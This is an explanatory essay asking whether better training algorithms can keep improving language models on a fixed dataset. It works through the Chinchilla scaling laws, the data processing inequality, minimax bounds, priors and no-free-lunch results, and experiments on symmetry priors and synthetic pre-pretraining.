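# Can a better training algorithm overcome the limits of a fixed dataset?

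## What it means to train on a fixed dataset

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers make one by running a training algorithm over a large collection of documents, called the dataset, which supplies most of the finished model's information about the world. If the dataset is fixed, so that no documents are added, can better algorithms still produce better models, and can they keep doing so? A dataset holds a limited amount of information, which suggests that the gains from better training will shrink and eventually stop. Whether this happens depends a lot on what counts as part of the dataset and how much of its content current methods already extract.

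### How a model learns from text

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An English token averages about four bytes, so a petabyte of clean text (10^15 bytes) is roughly 250 trillion tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026).

The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "She ordered a cup of", a decent model puts most of the probability on "tea" and "coffee" and almost none on "gravel". The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next stretch of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Meta's 8-billion-parameter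 version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, according to a comparison in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Researchers score a model by its surprise. The surprise at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the nat. A token that had probability one half costs 0.69 nats; one that had probability one in a hundred costs 4.61. The average over a text of T tokens is the model's loss on that text:

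L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A lower loss is better, but a model can score well on its own training text by memorising it. The more important measure is therefore held-out loss, the loss on text that the developers kept out of training. This measure is narrow but useful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that their models with lower held-out loss also did better on question-answering tests.

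No model can bring the held-out loss to zero. The woman in the example may want tea or coffee, and no model can tell which from the sentence. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is the entropy of text. A real model's loss above that entropy is its reducible loss, the only part that can be improved.

One full pass over the training data is an epoch. A developer who is short of text can make several passes, which helps up to a point. When Kim and colleagues repeatedly trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens, its held-out loss fell at first and then began to rise. The model had started to fit chance patterns in its training text that do not recur elsewhere, which is called overfitting. Making a model larger can also cause overfitting. In those experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers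 had tuned the number of epochs for each. Techniques that prevent overfitting are called regularisation. The most common technique, weight decay, pulls every parameter a little towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps moving it away from zero.

### What belongs to the dataset and what to the algorithm

Repeated passes make "amount of data" ambiguous. Our World in Data (2026) counts each example once, however often the model sees it, so a learner who studies 100 photographs of birds ten times has a dataset of 100. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write U for the number of unique tokens and N_E for the number of epochs, so the model sees U × N_E tokens in all. Fixing the dataset means fixing both U and the text itself.

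Everything else in the procedure belongs to the algorithm. That includes the architecture (the form of the function and its size), the objective (the score that training tries to lower), the optimiser (the rule for shifting the parameters), the regularisation and the number of passes. Kim and colleagues put the separation into a formula. They treat training as a routine 𝒜 that takes D tokens and a list of settings H and returns a model, and they ask for the lowest held-out loss that any settings can reach when computation is free:

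L*_D = min over H of L(𝒜(D, H))

The minimum is taken over the settings of one training routine. A different routine, such as one with another objective, has its own minimum, which could be lower. So when a developer reports that a model has stopped improving on a dataset, that result depends on both the dataset and the routine.

"Fixed dataset" also has a strict and a loose sense, and people who disagree about the question are often using different ones. In the strict sense, the learner gets the dataset and an algorithm, and no other source of information about the world. In the loose sense, developers add no new human-written data, but they may use other models, proof checkers, games or tests. For example, a company might train a model on ten trillion tokens of text, have that model rewrite the documents, and train again on the rewritten versions. The dataset is still fixed in the strict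 sense, because every word derives from the original text. If the model instead writes computer programs and the company runs them to see which ones work, the results add information that was not in the text. The dataset is then fixed only in the loose sense, and the model is no longer limited to what it can learn from the text.

### A formula for the loss

How much does held-out loss depend on the amount of data? The best-known answer comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

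L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula splits a trained model's loss into three parts. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which should equal the entropy of text. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with only N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B set the size of these two extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and this one the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built with its help.

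The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. Their constants came out significantly different, and the original team confirmed the cause: its fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text did further harm. The corrected law is

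L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Under the corrected law, the recommended ratio for a given compute budget is still about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio holds up even with sizable errors in the parameter counts.

If the dataset is fixed at one trillion tokens and the model grows without limit, the term 482.01/N^0.3478 shrinks to zero. A trillion to the power 0.3658 is about 24,500, and 2085.43 divided by 24,500 is 0.085, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.085 = 1.902 nats per token. A 50-billion-parameter model, the size that the 20-to-1 rule pairs with a trillion tokens, would score about 1.994. The 0.085 nats are reducible loss, but no increase in model size will remove them. On a geometric average, the infinitely large model gives the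 token that actually comes next about 92% of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it. Ten times as much text would remove 0.048 of the 0.085 nats.

The same calculation for other amounts of text, under both sets of constants, goes as follows.

| Training tokens (D) | Reducible loss left, corrected fit | Total loss, corrected fit | Reducible loss left, original fit | Total loss, original fit |
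|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.015 | 0.302 | 1.995 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 1.902 | 0.157 | 1.850 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 1.854 | 0.081 | 1.775 |
| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 1.828 | 0.031 | 1.724 |

At 100 billion tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, the two fits differ by 0.02 nats on the total loss. They disagree far more about how much of that total is reducible. Researchers can measure the total, but they have to extrapolate to split it into entropy and reducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, more than a third of the 0.085 nats in the example.

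An unlimited model on limited data is also the case in which the formula is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit because the losses were strangely high, and those were the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced the trouble to the plus sign. Adding the two penalties assumes that model size and data do not interact, and in their measurements they do. Raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k repairs much of the error:

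L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this reduces to the Chinchilla law. The simple law's errors reach several per cent where model size and data are most out of balance. An error of 3% on a loss of 1.9 is 0.057 nats, which is not much less than the 0.085 calculated in the example, so that figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Which terms an algorithm can change

More importantly, the 0.085 nats depend on the training method as well as on having only a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly trained their models for a single pass over the text, with one family of architectures and a standard optimiser. A, B, α and β describe that recipe, and a better algorithm can change all of them. Hoffmann and colleagues expected this, noting that both exponents were below one half and calling for future training methods that would raise them. There is some evidence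 that the exponents do change. After retuning regularisation for repeated data, Kim and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.02 for model size, compared with about 0.34 in the Chinchilla law.

Small changes in these constants have the same effect as adding a lot of text. If a new algorithm halves B and leaves the other constants unchanged, the leftover at a trillion tokens drops from 0.085 to 0.043 nats. The old algorithm would need about 6.7 times as much data (2^(1/0.3658)), or 6.7 trillion tokens, to get the same result. This factor is the new method's data efficiency multiplier, which is how many times as much data the reference method would need to match it.

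E is different because it partly reflects the entropy of text, which no training method can reduce. But the fitted value of E may be higher than that entropy. It includes all the loss that neither more parameters nor more tokens would have removed under the training recipe used in the experiments, and some of that loss may come from the recipe itself. For instance, a model that sees only a short stretch of preceding text will miss clues that lie further back, however large the model is.

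### Text and computation grow at different rates

For most of the history of language models, people had little reason to care about the limits of a fixed dataset, because more text was always available. That is changing because computation is now growing much faster than text. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for the computation that developers spend on pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, gives a more recent figure of 5 times a year since 2020 for the training of leading language models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, computation grows about 3,000-fold in five years, while web text grows by 16%.

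Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to the Chinchilla results, N and D should grow in equal proportion. A developer who follows this rule and uses 5 times more computation each year therefore needs about 2.2 times more text each year. Datasets grew at roughly this rate between 2010 and 2024, by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

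The newest estimate of the supply, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, to get about 510 trillion tokens. They then judged that between 10% and 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on. They scaled the result back up by as much as five times, because a model gains something from reading the same text more than once. Part of the 300 trillion is therefore an estimate of what repeated passes are worth, which depends on the algorithm, and not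 a count of distinct tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues also used the Chinchilla law to calculate what happens if models keep growing while the dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens. Larger models keep improving for a while, and then the loss levels off. The total improvement equals what a hundredfold increase in computation would bring if the dataset grew to match. The calculation assumes that the training recipe stays the same. They did not expect developers to keep it the same, and named data efficiency, synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data, such as images and video, as the most likely ways to keep improving models.

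## The argument that the data sets a ceiling

Developers who run short of text can change their training methods, and Villalobos and colleagues expected them to. Some researchers doubt that this can help for long. Their case, the ceiling argument, has four premises:

1. A trained model depends on the world only through its dataset.
2. Processing a dataset adds no information about the world.
3. The information that a model holds about the world limits what the model can do.
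4. Present methods already extract most of the information in the dataset.

If all four are true, better algorithms will bring smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none.

If the dataset is fixed in the strict sense, premise 1 is true by definition and premise 2 is a theorem with a short proof. Premise 3 holds for only some abilities. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about today's methods, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If those methods extract only a small part of the information in the data, the ceiling still exists but may be far above anything developers have built.

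### Why processing adds no information

The theorem comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, and it needs a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose that a village either has a well or does not, with equal probability. The dataset contains one sentence on the matter, by a traveller who gets such things right nine times in ten. Before reading the sentence, a reader's uncertainty is the entropy of the question, which is the average surprise at learning the answer:

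H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) = 0.693 nats

Afterwards one answer has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the same formula gives 0.325 nats. The mutual information between X (the truth about the well) and D (the dataset) is the average drop in uncertainty:

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the text is unrelated to the well. Conditional mutual information, I(X; D | Z), is the amount that D would still reveal about X to a reader who already knew a third thing, Z.

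*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this measure to training. X now stands for whatever part of the world matters to the task, D for the dataset and Z for the parameters of the trained model. Premise 1 becomes P(Z | X, D) = P(Z | D), which means that two worlds that yield the same dataset also yield the same model, apart from randomness in training. The usual shorthand is the chain X → D → Z.

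The proof adds up the information that D and Z together carry about X, in two different orders. A reader can look at the dataset and then the model, or at the model and then the dataset, and the total has to be the same:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D)

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

These equations are the chain rule for mutual information. A reader who already has the dataset learns nothing more about the world from a model made out of it, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

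I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z) ≤ I(X; D)

This is the data processing inequality. The model contains at most as much information about the world as the dataset does. The subtracted term, I(X; D | Z), is the information lost in training, which someone who already had the model could still learn from the dataset.

In the village example, suppose training is sloppy and the model stores the traveller's sentence the wrong way round one time in ten. The model is then wrong about the well 18% of the time and holds 0.222 nats of information about it. A more careful algorithm could raise this to 0.368 nats. The developers would need a second traveller's account to go higher.

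Training also involves chance. A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, sets the initial parameters and shuffles the text, so two runs on the same dataset produce two different models. Li and colleagues write R for all of this randomness. Because R carries no information about the world, I(X; D, R) = I(X; D), and repeating the proof with the pair (D, R) in place of D gives the same bound. One run may produce a better model than another because it loses less of the dataset's information, but the models from a thousand runs together contain no more information about the world than the dataset does. If a developer picks the best of these models by testing them on fresh text, that text is extra data and belongs in D.

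The theorem covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet and procedures with any number of steps, such as rewriting every document, training a model on the result and then training a second model on the first one's outputs. It fails to apply only when the procedure uses information about the world from outside the dataset. For example, if a proof checker checks the model's proofs, the bound rises by the amount of information in the checker's results that was not already in the dataset.

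### How much a limited sample can teach

Nobody knows the value of I(X; D) for a trillion tokens of web text, so the inequality does not give developers a number to compare with a model's score. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative. Statisticians have worked out exact limits for simpler problems, the easiest of which involves a coin.

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and the dataset is a record of n = 100 tosses. The obvious estimate of θ is the fraction of heads. If the coin is fair, the standard error of this estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is √(θ(1 − θ)/n) = √(0.25/100) = 0.05. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tosses, or 400. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a theorem in statistics, shows that no formula that is right on average has a smaller standard error than the fraction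 of heads.

Formulas that are not right on average can do better in particular cases. Someone who ignores the tosses and always answers 0.5 makes no error at all when the coin is fair, and a very large one when θ is 0.9. To rule out this kind of luck, statisticians often judge a method by its worst case. They find the value of θ at which each method does worst, and ask how small that worst error can be:

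R_n = min over methods of (max over θ of the expected squared error)

R_n is the minimax risk, and a proof that it is at least some number is a minimax lower bound. For the coin, the smallest possible worst-case root-mean-square error is exactly 1/(2(√n + 1)), or about 0.0455 for 100 tosses. The method that achieves this for 100 tosses adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the record, then takes the fraction of heads.

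So there is a better algorithm than the plain fraction. To match its worst-case accuracy on 100 tosses, the plain fraction would need 121, which gives the better method a data efficiency multiplier of 1.21. With 10,000 tosses, the plain fraction would need 10,201, and the multiplier falls to 1.02. No method can beat these figures in the worst case. The ceiling argument holds here because the plain fraction already extracts nearly everything in the data.

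There is no way round the limit because different coins can produce similar data. Suppose the coin is either fair or has θ = 0.55, with equal probability, and an observer must decide which after 100 tosses. A fair coin often gives 54 heads, and the other coin often gives 51. The best rule is to answer "fair" when there are 52 heads or fewer, and it is wrong about 31% of the time. After 400 tosses, the best rule is still wrong about 16% of the time. Any method that could estimate θ to within 0.01 from 100 tosses would also tell these two coins apart, so no such method exists. Proofs of minimax bounds usually work this way, by finding worlds that produce nearly the same data but call for different answers.

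Someone who predicts further coin tosses from the estimated θ will typically have a held-out loss of about 0.698 nats per toss. Of this, 0.693 is the entropy of a fair coin and about 0.005, or 1/(2n), is reducible. Ten times as many tosses would cut the reducible part by a factor of ten. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, ten times as much text cuts the corresponding part of a language model's loss by a factor of only 2.3.

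This slower rate might mean that language models use their data badly. It might also mean that language is much harder to learn than the bias of a coin, since some problems have slow rates that no algorithm can improve. For example, a learner might have to predict a number that depends on ten others in some unknown way. If the learner knows only that the number never changes too steeply, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/12), and halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. If the learner knows that the relationship is linear, halving the error takes only four times as much. A minimax bound therefore depends on which possibilities the learner can rule out in advance. Nobody has specified the set of possibilities for human text, so there is no minimax bound for language models to compare with the Chinchilla law.

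### What the theorem does and does not limit

The dataset does set a ceiling for plain facts. If it never mentions the village, training produces the same model whether or not the village has a well, and that model's answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. Fano's inequality, a standard result, extends this to partial information. If a quantity has 1,000 equally likely values and the dataset carries 1 nat of information about it, any model trained on that dataset will name the wrong value at least 75% of the time, however good the algorithm. Premise 3 therefore holds for questions of this kind, and only more information can raise the ceiling.

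The argument is much less convincing for skills. A hard disk with a copy of the dataset holds all of the dataset's information about the world, so it reaches the bound exactly, but it cannot answer questions. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A beginner who has read them has complete information about good moves in Shannon's sense, but will still play badly. Both the disk and the beginner lack the computation needed to turn information into skill, and the theorem assumes unlimited computation.

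The inequality also doesn't show how close any method comes to the bound. A model that ignored its dataset would satisfy it, with I(X; Z) = 0. Comparing the size of a model with the size of its dataset doesn't settle premise 4 either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and its training text takes up about 60 terabytes. Compressed to 1.9 nats per token, roughly what the corrected Chinchilla law predicts for a very good model, the text would still fill about 5 terabytes, or 320 times the size of the model. The model must have lost almost all of the text's exact wording. But much of that wording reflects a writer's choice between equally good phrases, and losing it removes little knowledge of the world. Nobody has a reliable way to measure lost wording and lost knowledge separately.

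The theorem implies that gains in information end eventually, but it does not determine their timing or order. In the example of an unlimited model and a trillion tokens, the Chinchilla law left 0.085 nats of reducible loss. That allows at most 85 improvements of 0.001 nats or more. A single new algorithm could also remove half of that loss next year, even after a decade of small improvements. Diminishing returns are a reasonable guess about research in general, but they do not follow from the data processing inequality.

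### Who has argued that the ceiling is near

Mathematics cannot settle premise 4, so the people who believe it have relied on experience. The boldest statement of it is by James Betker, who was then working at OpenAI and had trained a very large number of image and text generators. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), he reported that nearly all models with enough parameters and training time end up behaving the same way if they learn from the same data. Image generators with quite different architectures produced the same pictures, and so did generators that build a picture piece by piece and those that start from noise and gradually remove it. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is determined by "your dataset, nothing else", and that the name of a chatbot really refers to its dataset.

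Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) also suggests, from one example, that a dataset may set an upper limit on what any method can learn from it. Researchers spent about a year making hundreds of changes to an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Trained on the same data, the alternative performed about as well as the transformer. The essay also describes the history of the field as a series of new data sources: labelled photographs in 2012, the web after 2017, human ratings of answers in 2022 and automatic checkers in 2024. It argues that the algorithms behind each advance were decades old or had substitutes that would have worked as well.

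These observations are worth taking seriously, because people who have trained many models have seen many promising changes make no difference. But two methods that perform equally well may both be at the ceiling, or a shared weakness may keep both well below it. The methods that Betker and Freethink compare are all neural networks that learn by small adjustments to fit the training data, so a weakness in that approach would affect them all equally. Betker's essay also gives no measurements, and its condition of "enough weights and training time" is a problem when data is scarce, because more of either can then lead to overfitting. The historical argument is also open to another interpretation, because if the web was available for years before transformers made it useful at scale, some of the progress came from the algorithm.

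A weaker form of the argument does not need premise 4. *Will scaling work* presents a sceptical case which accepts that algorithms will become more data-efficient, but holds that each such improvement happens only once, while the amount of data needed grows exponentially. In this case, developers would need 100,000 times as much data as they seem to have. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of data efficiency, so two or three would hardly matter. However, this objection is about keeping up with the old rate of growth. A method that doubled data efficiency would still produce a better model from the same text.

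Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the limits of data in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he predicted that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computation keeps growing while "we have but one internet". This prediction is narrower than the ceiling argument it is often quoted to support. He also called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached peak data. In an earlier interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, he had said the data situation was "quite good".

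Sutskever's talk was about the supply of text, not how much a method can learn from existing text. He listed better algorithms among the things still improving, and according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he also thought existing data could take AI further. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar point in an interview with Timothy B. Lee a few days later. He took "as we know it" to refer to the quick gains from adding more of the internet, which developers had mostly used up.

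Sutskever's later statements go against premise 4. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he repeated that the data is "very clearly finite" and described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. A few days later, The Decoder reported his clarification that scaling up current methods would keep improving models, but something important would still be missing. When Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, Sutskever said the company had research that deserved to be scaled up, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). The company had given no public demonstration in its two years, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has found a better way to learn.

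Sutskever thinks a better training algorithm exists because people learn better than models do. In the interview with Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than humans. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. Evolution may explain part of this. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be drawing on much inherited knowledge. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, yet people learn them well, which suggested to Sutskever that humans have a better learning algorithm. He allowed that neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the algorithm harder to copy.

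If Sutskever is right, current methods leave much of the information in their data unused. But people and language models learn from different data. A teenager also sees and handles things, tries out ideas and asks questions, which provides information that is not in any text. The example shows that a learner can manage with far less text than a language model needs, but not how much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm and how much from the senses or from what evolution built in.

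## What the algorithm assumes before it sees the data

According to premise 1, a trained model depends on the world only through its dataset. But training has two inputs, the data and the algorithm, and people choose the algorithm. If the algorithm favours answers that happen to be true, the model can be right about things the dataset leaves open. An algorithm's preference for some answers over others before it sees any data is called its prior, or inductive bias. Most parts of a training recipe contribute to this prior. Weight decay, for example, favours functions with small parameters.

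### Each prior has its own ceiling

The coin from the previous section shows how much a prior can be worth. After 100 tosses, the plain fraction of heads has a standard error of 0.05. Now suppose the coin comes from a mint whose coins are all nearly fair, with θ typically about 0.03 away from one half. A learner can use this fact by adding 150 imaginary heads and 150 imaginary tails to the record:

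estimate = (heads + 150) / (100 + 300)

With the prior, the typical error for coins from this mint is 0.025. The plain fraction would need 400 tosses instead of 100 to match that, so the prior replaces 300 tosses and the data efficiency multiplier is 4. With no new data, the reducible loss drops from 0.005 to 0.00125 nats per toss.

The same method works for any problem. Let π(θ) be the probability that a learner gives to each possible state of the world before it sees the data. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities, and the learner predicts by averaging over the possibilities that remain:

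p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) π(θ)

p(x | D) = Σ_θ p(x | θ) p(θ | D)

A learner that does this exactly is the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior and dataset. Any other predictor q has an expected loss of

−Σ p(x | D) ln p(x | D) + Σ p(x | D) ln [p(x | D) / q(x)]

The first sum is the same for every q. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if q makes the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal predictor. If the prior is correct, no algorithm can do better on average than that predictor. But a learner with a better prior has a higher limit on the same data.

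The data processing inequality still holds, because it limits only the information that the data add. A learner that initially treats every value of θ as equally likely gets about 1.9 nats of information about θ from 100 tosses. A learner that starts with the mint's prior gets only 0.14 nats, because the prior already contains most of the information the tosses could provide. Even so, its final error on a coin from the mint is half that of the first learner.

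A wrong prior does harm. If the coin is bent and θ is 0.8, the learner with 300 imaginary tosses will estimate about 0.575 after 100 real ones and about 0.73 after 1,000. The plain fraction of heads is typically within 0.04 of θ after the first 100. This harm is why the mint's prior does not contradict the minimax bound, which concerns the worst possible coin. A rigid assumption is worse, because a learner that rules out every θ above 0.6 will never reach 0.8, however many tosses it gets.

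### Why "no free lunch" does not rule out better algorithms

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that, in one sense, a prior's gains in some worlds and its losses in others cancel out. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A learning algorithm guesses each morning's result from the mornings before, and there are 128 such algorithms. Each one makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one, so averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm is wrong half the time.

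The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to larger problems. Every algorithm has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen, when the average is taken over all possible ways of labelling the examples with two labels. This average gives every labelling equal weight. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, two tasty mornings don't help predict the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting every labelling equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

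Real data have much more structure than random strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a structured string has a program much shorter than itself. At most one string in 500 billion can be shortened by five bytes or more, while a good language model can compress English text to about a twelfth of its size. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neural networks have a prior that suits such structured data. It found that GPT-3 strongly favours number sequences that come from short formulas, and that language models with random parameters have the same preference before any training. Networks designed for images also learned to predict airline delays from tables that the researchers had rearranged into pictures.

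Lattimore and Hutter argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a general preference for simplicity is enough to succeed on all structured problems. The ideal version of this preference is Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes' rule to a prior that roughly halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Practical algorithms can only approximate it, and nobody knows how close they come.

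Developers who use the data to choose a method still rely on a prior. They usually do this by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and keeping whichever method predicts it best. Averaged over all possible worlds, this does no better than keeping the method that predicts it worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that researchers who prefer cross-validation are therefore assuming that some kinds of world are more likely than others. The No Free Lunch theorems rule out an algorithm that is better in every conceivable world, but developers only need one that is better in this world.

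### Building in a symmetry

In image recognition, a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the photograph. A convolutional network has this translation symmetry built in, because it applies the same small filter at every position. It also assumes that nearby pixels are the most relevant to each other. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others, has to learn much of this from examples.

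d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, combined the two. Most layers of their transformer behave like convolutions at the start, and training can then loosen them. They trained this model and a plain transformer on parts of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. When they used fewer images they ran more epochs, so each model processed the same total number. The last column of the table estimates, by interpolation, how much of ImageNet the plain transformer would need to match the other model.

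| Share of ImageNet used | Accuracy, plain transformer | Accuracy, with convolutional start | Share the plain transformer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 47% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | more than 100% |

The prior remains useful as data grows, even though the accuracy gap shrinks from 13 points to 1.5. The data efficiency multiplier falls much less, from about 2 to about 1.6 at half of ImageNet. The gap shrinks mostly because both models improve more slowly as they get more data. The model with the convolutional start was also somewhat larger, but the gap was just as wide when d'Ascoli and colleagues compared models of equal size on 10% of the data. *ViTAEv2* (2022) reports a larger gain in data efficiency. Its small transformer with built-in image priors did about as well on 20%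 of ImageNet as its baseline did on all of it.

d'Ascoli and colleagues let training loosen the convolutions because strict ones can hold a model back when it has plenty of data, much as a rigid assumption about the coin would. In their trained model, the early layers still relied on position, while several later layers had almost stopped using it.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that a good prior becomes more valuable as the dataset grows for networks that predict the forces on atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and some architectures have this rule built in. Using up to 34 million molecules, they fitted a law of the same form as the Chinchilla law to four architectures. The data exponent β was 0.31 for the network with no built-in symmetry, 0.39 and 0.50 for two intermediate designs, and 0.75 for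 the one with the richest geometric features. Halving the error from limited data takes about nine times as many molecules at 0.31 and 2.5 times as many at 0.75.

A developer can also teach the symmetry by training on rotated copies of the data, a form of data augmentation. The copies add no new measurements, only the assumption that rotation makes no difference, so augmentation is another way of supplying a prior. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, augmentation did not stop the gap from growing. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, studied interacting rigid bodies and found that augmentation could close the gap in data efficiency, given enough epochs. The two studies used different tasks, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four architectures differ in more than their symmetry, so it is unclear how much of the change in the exponent comes from symmetry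 itself. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results show that a change of architecture can alter how fast a model improves with data, as well as give it an initial advantage.

### Training on brackets before text

Text has no symmetry as simple as rotation, so some researchers have instead tried to give language models a useful prior by first training them on abstract sequences generated by a short program, a method they call pre-pretraining. A common choice is strings of brackets from Dyck languages, in which every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of the same type. Other choices include sorted lists and lists with the duplicates removed. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so any benefit has to come from a better starting point for learning.

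The first reports in 2026 were encouraging. In January, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) trained small models on a few million tokens of this kind and then on ordinary data. With this warm-up, the models reached the same loss using 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, which correspond to data efficiency multipliers of about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. In separate tests on tasks such as recall and arithmetic, the benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which suggests that it came from the structure of the sequences.

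In March 2026, Lee, Han and colleagues used sequences from a more varied source in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change in steps, with one rule setting each cell's next state from its neighbours. Their grids were 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell, and they generated a new rule for every sequence from a small random neural network. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier ones. After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of these sequences, models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was about 4 to 6% lower, equivalent to a loss reduction of roughly 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The warm-up even did better than one with 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model learns mostly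 shallow word patterns from its first text, whereas it has to infer a rule to predict each automaton.

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) tested the idea on larger models in September. The models had 500 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text, mostly after a warm-up on bracket strings. On one data mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens with the warm-up, and 62.0 after 84 billion without it. The warm-up therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, for about 1% more computation. At 7 billion parameters it still helped, but by only 0.6 points on average.

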